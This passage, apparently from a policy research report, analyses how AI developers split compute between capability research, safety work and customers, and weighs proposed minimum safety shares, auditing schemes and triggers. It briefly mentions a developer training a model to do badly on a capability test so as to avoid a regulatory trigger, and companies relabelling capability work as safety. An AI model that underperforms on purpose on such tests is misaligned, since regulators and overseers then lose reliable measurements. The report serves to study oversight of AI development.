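Founder control can also be used against people who ask for more caution, as at Meta. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

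The legal form adds a weaker constraint. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit against the company's mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Both a larger safety budget and a faster race to cure cancer could fit that mission. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors strike the balance, so the people an AI accident might harm cannot sue over it.

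### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace the directors of the for-profit company. Its safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Stopping a release affects revenue a great deal, but this power doesn't let the committee decide how many chips alignment researchers get.

The foundation also has limited independence from the company because nearly all its directors sit on the company's board, as critics note in Fortune (2026). If those directors approved a low safety budget for the company, the foundation could overrule it only if they reversed their own decision.

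OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board used its strongest power when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute wasn't publicly about budgets, but its outcome may discourage directors from trying to force a budget on Altman now. There is no public report of the foundation changing how OpenAI divides its compute.

Altman can redirect OpenAI quickly on his own. When Google's Gemini 3 drew attention away from ChatGPT in late 2025, he declared a "code red". OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents, and encouraged employees to move temporarily to improving ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. The speed of this shift is evidence against strong inertia in staffing, and it suggests that the mission entity plays little part in ordinary decisions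 about who works on what.

### What an extra chip earns

Two hypothetical developers each take in $1,000 a month and spend $300 on serving their users. The first charges by use, while the second has 50 subscribers who pay $20 each and 950 users who pay nothing. If everyone's use rises by half, serving costs rise to $450 at both developers. Revenue rises to $1,500 at the first but stays at $1,000 at the second, so after serving costs the first has $350 more each month and the second has $150 less.

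Anthropic is more like the first company, and OpenAI is more like the second. So we would expect Anthropic's managers to be more tempted to take chips from research and safety to serve customers, and OpenAI's managers to limit free use to protect research.

The available figures show the opposite. OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its 2025 increase in compute spending on serving users, while Anthropic spent only about a fifth of its increase in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers. OpenAI apparently valued users for more than their current payments, since the projects it paused in the code red included advertising, which could have earned money from free users. Anthropic reserved a minimum amount of compute for model development even though customers were waiting.

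The periods differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Anthropic's expensive purchase of short-term compute in the third quarter fits the original expectation better.

How a company charges probably matters more when money is short. OpenAI could free some chips by lowering the limits on free accounts, without losing any subscription revenue that month. Anthropic has less room to do this, because free access took at most 7% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If its managers needed chips for an urgent safety project, they would have to turn away paying customers or take the chips from research. But they could calculate fairly precisely what the project cost in lost sales, which might make it easier to approve or to refuse.

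Anthropic does not keep all of the revenue from an extra chip. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of the year, but only 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023. All three also rent chips to Anthropic and sell competing models. Amazon can thus receive part of a customer's payment as a marketplace fee and another part as payment for chips, then invest money back in Anthropic.

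### Money from a parent

Amodei has said that a developer that ordered compute for tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if growth were only fivefold. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs don't face that risk alone, because a parent with other profits can absorb the losses from a bad forecast. They should therefore be able to order chips more boldly and keep a research programme going for longer without sales. But someone outside the unit can end that support for reasons unrelated to the research.

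Google's ownership protected DeepMind from the consequences of its losses but limited its independence. DeepMind lost money for years after Google bought it in 2014, and its parent group eventually waived about £1.1 billion of its debt. An independent start-up with those accounts would probably have had to find customers or close. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and had not got one. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and gave the combined unit a larger role in products.

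DeepMind now has to compete for chips with Anthropic, a rival developer, as well as with the rest of Google. Google has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and it rents chips to Anthropic. Assigning a TPU to Anthropic brings Google rent and may raise the value of its stake, while assigning the same chip to DeepMind gives Google better models of its own. Alphabet doesn't publish figures that would show which use has had priority.

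Meta has shown that a parent company can cut an AI unit's staff while raising its spending on compute. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, months after creating it, but spared the newest team of highly paid researchers and continued to build data centres. This is consistent with chips being harder to give up than people, but also with Meta's leaders thinking they had hired too many people in the older teams.

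Developers haven't needed a rich parent company to grow fast, since OpenAI and Anthropic probably both had more compute than Meta's lab at the end of 2025. Investors and suppliers provided some of what a parent would have. Alphabet, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that bought another $26 billion of shares when Anthropic listed. These Class N shares have no general vote, so the suppliers influence Anthropic mainly through contracts, which pay for particular equipment but let Anthropic decide how to divide its use.

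SpaceXAI is a third kind of unit, because its parent rents chips to competitors such as Anthropic. A SpaceXAI researcher who wants those chips for an experiment, on capability or safety, has to offer Musk something worth more than the rent. Putting a dollar figure on every experiment should make weak capability research easier to cut. It should especially disadvantage safety research, whose benefits are difficult to express in dollars.

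The rental is the best public evidence that a developer will let someone else use chips that could have trained its own models. Because Musk controls SpaceX, no trust, foundation or outside shareholder had to approve it. But SpaceX may have rented out mostly new capacity, so its own researchers may have lost nothing they already had. SpaceX can also end the deal at short notice, which may make the rental closer to a temporary pause than a lasting cut.

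### Research without much revenue

At the two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, investors have funded research budgets that sales could not cover. Z.ai's listing document reports revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024 and research and development costs of about 2.2 billion yuan, or about 7 yuan of research for every yuan of sales. In the first half of 2025 the ratio was above 8. MiniMax spent about $6 on research for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $3.40 in the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue was about $53 million.

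Anthropic's ratio is much lower. It spent about $1.03 on compute for research, training and internal use for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and 36 cents a year later. Those figures leave out researchers' salaries, which the Chinese figures include, but salaries could hardly account for such a large gap.

Outside funding frees a young developer from sales targets only while investors keep renewing it, and these ratios suggest how a downturn could affect research budgets. If investors had refused Z.ai any more money in 2024, it would have had to cut its research budget by 86%, even if it had spent all its revenue on research. Anthropic could have paid its research compute bill for the first half of 2026 out of revenue.

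Z.ai and MiniMax also earn money differently. In the period its listing document covers, Z.ai made most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, while MiniMax sells consumer apps and online access to its models. An extra chip therefore added less to sales at Z.ai than at MiniMax. If sales drove how the companies divided their compute, Z.ai should have put a larger share of its chips into research than MiniMax did. The comparison barely tests this, though, because both companies were spending far more on research than they earned.

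Neither document appears to report safety spending separately. Listing in Hong Kong let outsiders calculate how heavily these companies invest in research, but not how much of that research is safety work.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has no products, so it can use all its chips for research. Its founding statement said that its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that the company trails larger rivals in research compute by less than their fundraising suggests, because they use so much of their compute for inference.

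He said his company had raised $3 billion in total. Anthropic spent about twice that on compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone, so not having to serve customers doesn't make up for his company's lower income.

Safe Superintelligence has no products, but it still needs money for chips. Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in the company, named it as one of the few AI companies that need massive compute contracts, according to an item on the page of The Information's *Meta’s $30 Billion Data Center Deal Sets a Template for Funding AI*. The company hasn't published its accounts or the share of its spending that goes to safety. It might struggle to define that share, since it describes safety and capability as problems to solve together. It is therefore still debatable whether a developer without products protects safety work better than one with customers.

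### What a listing adds

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 requires it to publish accounts every quarter, so a slowdown in revenue or a jump in short-term compute will become public within months. A company's listing can also reveal its partners' business terms. The terms of Anthropic's compute deal, for example, became public through SpaceX's filing (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). But the required accounts don't include a line for safety spending.

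OpenAI has put off its own stock market listing, reportedly until 2027, so outsiders still depend on leaks for information about its finances. A critic of its structure told Fortune that if the foundation's control makes it hard to list at a good valuation, OpenAI may ask the state attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement that underpins that control. A listing could produce better data on OpenAI's spending but also weaken the foundation, which is meant to oversee the company.

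A stock market listing is often said to add pressure to grow. Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote the founders out, so that pressure has to work through the share price. A low price makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to pay researchers in shares. It also lowers the value of the founders' own stakes, which were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

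Shareholders won't necessarily push for more compute. Khaleej Times reports that in the weeks before the listing, investors had grown sceptical that returns would justify the industry's enormous spending. Such investors might reward Anthropic for ordering fewer chips or for dropping research that doesn't lead to sales. Pressure to drop that research could hurt safety research more than capability research.

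For now Anthropic can ignore much of this, because the market can't quickly force a company with so much cash to cut anything. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private placement raised another $107.3 billion, of which about $2 billion was for shares the founders sold. Together, that would cover more than two years of payments under its commitments, at the average annual rate until 2030, even with no revenue.

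Lenders may have more influence than shareholders in the long run. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and would like to borrow. Thezvi puts Anthropic's bonds one notch below that grade. The founders can defeat a shareholder resolution with their 50.1% vote, but they can't make a bank lend to a company that is giving up revenue for safety.

The first weeks after the listing provide a small test of the new shareholders' influence. In its registration document, Anthropic had warned that, in thezvi's reading, it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. It had also warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. Eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced the training delay and transfers to safety teams anyway. The new shareholders evidently didn't prevent this. However, the company had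 planned at least part of the delay before listing, and it had just raised more money than any company before it. A better test would come when the share price is falling and a rival has the stronger model.

OpenAI's plans give no sign that staying private restrains spending growth. During 2026 it raised its projected compute spending through 2030 from about $600 billion to about $750 billion, even though its losses have grown, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint.

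### Too few companies, all growing

Anthropic does not clearly stand out from other developers in safety staffing, although it should if control by a mission-minded group raises safety spending. Assuming its headcount grew at a steady rate over the year to September 2026, Glass.ai's March count implies that about 3.7% of its employees were safety staff, compared with about 3.3% at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. The difference is far too small to be meaningful in such a rough and disputed count.

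Legal form doesn't explain the differences between the companies any better. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations with a separate body to guard their mission, yet the share of compute going to research fell at OpenAI in 2025 and apparently rose at Anthropic over the following year. Founder control doesn't explain the differences either, since SpaceX rents chips to a rival while Anthropic can't get as many as it needs.

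With only eight companies to compare, almost any difference in spending has several possible causes. Besides their share classes, Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their founders, customers, chips, age and how they recorded their costs. All the large developers were also adding compute fast enough for managers to satisfy several teams at once, which hides what they would do if they had to choose. And companies don't acquire their structures at random. People who cared about safety designed Anthropic's, so a high safety budget there could come from their convictions and might have been the same under an ordinary board.

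A change of structure within one company would be more informative than another comparison between companies. OpenAI's postponed listing could provide such a change to study if the company published its compute split for several quarters before and after. Anthropic's rules also provide for one. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day countdown begins, after which the company buys back the Class F share and other shareholders take over the founders' votes. The trust would keep its majority of the board, so any later change in the share of resources going to safety would be some evidence of how much the founders had mattered.

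## Which rules could protect a safety share or move compute away from capability research?

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation is publicly known to have changed how its company divides compute. Several authors have proposed outside rules that might do so. Some of these rules would guarantee safety work a minimum share, while others would limit capability research directly. Any such rule has to specify what total the share applies to, what work counts, when the duty starts and who checks compliance.

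### What each proposal would fix

Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) calls for developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number.

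The most detailed plan is *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its options include minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, and an age limit on the models that may help with AI research. The group wrote it a week after more than 1,000 employees of AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

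| Proposal | What it fixes | What counts | When it starts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of research and development budgets | Safety and ethical use | No trigger | Nobody; it is an appeal |
| ptd | 25% of compute, rising with capability | Safety | At 205 ECI points | Developers themselves, perhaps under government pressure |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | For example, at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety | Safety research whose code and results the company publishes | By the time AI fully automates coding, with pilots of 5–20% for safety now | The US government, through auditors inside the companies |
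| AI Futures Project, age limit | Models that help with AI research must have finished training about nine months earlier | Any AI research that a model conducts or assists | As above | As above |

The percentages differ more than they appear to because they apply to different totals. If a developer uses half its compute for research, a third of research compute is 17% of its total compute. The AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of total compute. With 70% going to customers, that leaves 5% for capability research, so safety would get 83% of research compute (25 of every 30 units). Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026 was 6%.

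ptd takes the 25% from nuclear power, where by the post's account plants often spend at least 20 to 30% of their capital costs on safety. The trigger also comes from a nuclear comparison. The post starts with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it calls arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model then scored 169, and ptd assumes that every five points double the danger. Another 36 points would multiply the damage by about 147, to between $440 billion and $880 billion. That range includes $700 billion, the post's figure for the Chernobyl disaster.

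ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. A share of a power plant's construction cost is also a weak guide to how many chips alignment researchers can use. And the trigger comes very late, only five points below the score at which the post expects AI to outperform top human experts. ptd defends the proposal as something companies might accept, which would set a precedent for stricter rules.

An age limit on models needn't move any compute away from capability research. A developer could keep two-thirds of its compute there as long as its researchers used older AI assistants. The AI Futures Project likes this option partly because it would have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so sceptics have less reason to oppose it.

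### How much a smaller share slows research

Halving the compute for capability research would not halve its speed if researchers gave up their least useful experiments first. Gan models this with an equation for the speed at which capability advances:

speed = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the developer's total compute and x is the share used for capability research. F is how capable the best model already is, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model that good. The elasticity ε, between 0 and 1, is how strongly speed responds to compute. The starting shares of compute are 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. These shares and the elasticity of one half are assumptions.

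If a regulator cut the research share of compute from 50% to 40%, research would have 80% of the compute it would otherwise have had. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would keep about 89% of its speed (the square root of 0.8). It would keep 94% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 80% with an elasticity of 1.

The delay is smaller than the loss of speed suggests, because total compute doubles every six months in the model. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The same formula gives about 19.3 months with a constant 40% research share and 22.1 months with a 25% share.

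The equation implies a much larger slowdown under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. A research share of 5% instead of 50% leaves 32% of the speed. The group assumes that safety work would also advance capability as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research, which raises the figure to 45%. So even a rule that took away nine-tenths of capability researchers' chips might only halve their speed. The group has its own model of AI progress, and these figures are not its forecast.

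### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

In Gan's model, a regulator wants more safety research but caps customers' loss of service at about two months' worth over the 18 months. If only customers give up compute, their share falls from 45% to 35%, the safety share rises to almost 15%, and new capabilities arrive on time.

If the compute comes from capability research instead, future capabilities arrive later. This gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one, although people also live with each dangerous model for longer. In the baseline, the extra preparation matters more. Starting from the 35% and 15% shares, moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety reduces the danger 25% more than moving it from customers does.

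But slowing research hurts customers too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. How much the wait for chips hurts them depends on whether they could use those chips.

| Once capability research finishes | Customers' share of compute | Danger removed per unit of lost service if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
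|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Break-even | 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| Customers can't use any larger share | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

If customers would get more than the break-even share of 63.5% of compute after the research finishes, each month of delay hurts them a lot, and taking chips for safety work from customers now does less harm. Capability research should contribute chips if the customers' share would be lower, because delay then hurts them little.

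The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change. Once capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the better place to take compute from, however much customers can use. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that capability research should give up the compute there. But the 73% also covers free users, internal use and safety work. Subtracting 7% for free users, the most that Tom's Hardware allowed for them, and 4% for safety would leave 62%, just under the 64% at which the answer changes. Capability research's true share could be higher, since the 73% is a minimum, or lower, since the 62% still includes internal use.

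The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If it loses value faster than the model assumes, the threshold rises to 240%, so the compute for safety should always come from capability research. If it loses value more slowly, the threshold falls to 43%, and the compute should come from customer service in both of the table's cases. A regulator would have to choose between these assumptions with little evidence.

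Gan assumes the model's probabilities of catastrophe rather than estimating them. The main scenario uses a 75% chance of humans losing control of AI, taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan also tries 25%. Among the tested schedules in which only customers pay, the best one cuts the probability from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The funding threshold is 63.5% in both cases, so who should pay doesn't depend on which of the two probabilities is used.

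### Fixing a share before anyone knows what works

Whoever writes a rule has to set its percentages before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tests how much this uncertainty raises the probability of catastrophe under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, the probability with shares fixed in advance is within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve by picking the best constant shares from the same list.

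The loss is so small because, in those ten cases, the regulator already knows how much service and delay each rule will produce. It lacks only the exact benefit, and the same rules rank near the top however productive safety research is. When safety work advances capability, research slows less and customers lose less, so a regulator who had known this could have required a larger safety share. In the main case where customers can use all the freed chips, not knowing this loses up to 5.9 points.

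These results compare only constant shares, and keeping the share constant does more harm than the ignorance does. For the same loss of service, constant shares reduce the assumed 75% to 57.7%, while a twelve-step schedule reduces it to 51%. The schedule gives safety more than a third of compute at the start and lowers its share to 5% by the halfway point, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows.

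The AI Futures Project also criticises constant shares, but it would change them in the opposite direction from Gan. In Gan's calculations, any cuts to capability research come mostly at the start. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is most valuable late, when models are more dangerous and also clever enough to help with alignment.

Much of this disagreement is about whether better AI models make safety research more productive. The baseline assumes they don't. In the model, saving safety work for later is better only if productivity rises more than threefold over the 18 months. That seems possible if AI automates alignment research as fast as other research, but nobody has measured it.

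### Logging, sorting and auditing compute

These shares mean little unless outsiders can check them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a developer could keep accounts of its chips.

A company would start by logging every job in a database, recording the hours of chip time, the type of chip, who ran the job and which model or data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify that agent. The company would then convert the different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity sat idle.

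Next it would sort the jobs, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count any work that advances capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic used a similar rule in its July figures for work that served safety and capability equally.

In one of their examples, the finished accounts look like this:

| Use of compute | Example share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
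| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that doesn't advance capability | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of any company. Dean and Larsen contrast 66% for capability research, presumably the 64% plus the 2%, with 20% at a company that has slowed down, where customers would get 51%.

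The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. A third-party auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen want developers to include the figures initially in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

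Selecting projects at random, in proportion to their compute, makes large ones hard to hide. A project with 10% of the compute in the pool has a 96% chance of appearing among 30 picks. One with 1% has a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, but would almost certainly appear within a year of fortnightly reports. Once a project appears, the check depends on whether its description is honest and a reader can recognise capability work.

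Misclassified work is therefore the main weakness. A team may sincerely regard its project as safety research even if it also makes models stronger, and a company under a limit has a strong incentive to accept that label. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown that companies would gain so much by evading. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the method could tell 66% from 20%, but it could not verify a 4% share of non-capability research, because the error would be larger than the share itself.

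The AI Futures Project proposes to address the classification problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they count as safety research. A company that hid capability work there would then give its discoveries to competitors. However, researchers may avoid using the company's production code so that they don't have to publish it, which would make some safety experiments less relevant. The group would allow some exceptions and start with a minimum safety share of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm if companies misused all of it.

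Auditors could more easily check the share of compute that serves customers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of training and inference compute among the claims a verification system could cover, and Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can distinguish training from inference. But inference does not always serve customers. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and record this as customer use. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying such data or training on customers' conversations.

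### What laws and pledges require

Recent American bills and laws mainly address risks and accidents. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers to publish a safety framework, send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require reports about internal models that can substantially speed up AI research.

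According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act mostly turns the approach of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law. None of the duties in these summaries requires a company to publish how it divides its compute. Dean and Larsen want to add those figures to SB 53 frameworks, which suggests that the law doesn't already require them. Laws outside the United States may differ.

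Anthropic has publicly supported slowing down, but as of September its draft bill did not reflect this. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that ideas such as Dario Amodei's on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into legal language (quoted in Zvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

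A strong federal law also faces a probable veto from President Trump. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that after the November elections an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, which Wiblin considers pretty hard.

Six companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the findings. None of these commits the companies to spending a set share of their compute on safety. In early December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

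Those auditors could in principle also check compute accounts. So could the four organisations that OpenAI brought in on 16 November, whose staff can see some of its source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these organisations' first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards.

Unenforced promises have a poor record. A Future of Life Institute report found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A promise to reserve a share of compute for safety would probably be one of the easier ones to weaken if each company defined and checked its own share.

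### Objections to a fixed share

Developers can come to treat a required minimum safety share as all they need to provide. If the legal minimum were 25%, a developer that already gave safety 30% of its compute could cut this to 25% and still comply. A safety team asking for more would have to explain why the legal standard was not enough. OpenAI's 2023 promise is little help in judging this risk, since the team it was meant for reportedly never came near the promised share. A minimum that rises with capability, as ptd suggests, would at least keep raising the standard.

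A safety budget can also grow faster than teams can find useful projects for it. Suppose a developer's compute quadruples in a year while a rule raises safety's share from 6% to 25%. Safety teams would have to find uses for about 17 times as much compute, and they could not hire and train people nearly that fast. Managers might fill the quota with oversized experiments or by relabeling other work as safety.

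Gan's model accounts for diminishing returns to safety compute, but not for a shortage of staff. In the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share fivefold, from 5% to 25%, speeds up learning by only 62%. The increase could still be worthwhile if a catastrophe is at all likely, but the diminishing returns are a reason to raise the share in steps. The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate safety compute to outside nonprofits, which may have ideas for experiments but too few chips.

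A fixed share is itself a form of inertia. If managers learn that safety needs only 10%, a 25% minimum stops them from moving the other 15% elsewhere. If they learn that it needs 40%, they are free to provide it, but the rule does not encourage them to. The minimum is therefore a ratchet in favour of safety, which its supporters may want as a counterweight to long contracts and commercial pressure. It protects the amount spent on safety but does not improve the choice of experiments.

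The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk to a fixed share of compute. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each developer creates, and the government would limit it, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Each company could then choose whichever mix of delay, monitoring and research reduced its risk most cheaply. But assessors' estimates can differ by a factor of ten, and the group itself warns that companies would press for low estimates and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder but harder to manipulate in these ways.

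### Zero-based reviews, triggers and expiry dates

Zero-based budgeting is the most direct way to counter inertia, because managers must justify their whole budget, not only the change since last year. The US Department of Agriculture tried it in the early 1960s. Aaron Wildavsky and Arthur Hammond interviewed officials there and reported in *Comprehensive versus Incremental Budgeting in the Department of Agriculture* (1965) that it took a great deal of work and changed few decisions.

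Jimmy Carter introduced zero-based budgeting as governor of Georgia. Thomas Lauth found in *Zero-Base Budgeting in Georgia State Government* (1978) that officials there still largely worked from the previous year's figures. Carter brought the method to federal agencies as president in 1977, and the Reagan administration dropped it in 1981.

Wildavsky was a leading defender of the view that officials can't review everything from scratch, so his verdict is not entirely neutral. Government departments also have legal duties and permanent staff that they can't drop after a review, while an AI developer can reassign chips within days. A zero-based review might therefore change more at a developer, but the change could easily be for the worse, since a safety team would have to defend all its chips at once against teams with sales figures. Teams would also spend more time lobbying if reviews were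 frequent.

A triggered share changes only when a specified event occurs, so it doesn't need constant review. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes first defining which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed the threshold into such research, the government would offer it incentives to move resources into safer automation or into serving customers. This costs nothing while the danger remains hypothetical, and managers can prepare for the change.

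Its weakness is the trigger. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors would probably catch this. The group also worries that by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, it may have passed more dangerous milestones. Because the best score rarely falls, a share tied to it will rise but almost never come down.

An expiry date would force someone to reconsider a minimum safety share, but what happens by default matters a great deal. If a 25% minimum lapses after two years, a developer that never wanted it can go back to 6% by waiting. If the minimum instead stays until lawmakers replace it, it may remain at 25% for as long as they can't agree.

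Ending a limit on capability research all at once is riskier than ending it gradually. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so a purely American limit might not last much longer than that. If a developer then raised capability research from 5% of compute back to 50%, researchers would immediately have ten times as many chips. Assuming research speed has an elasticity of one half with respect to compute, their speed would more than triple when models were more capable than ever. Raising the limit by five percentage points a month would spread the same increase over nine months.
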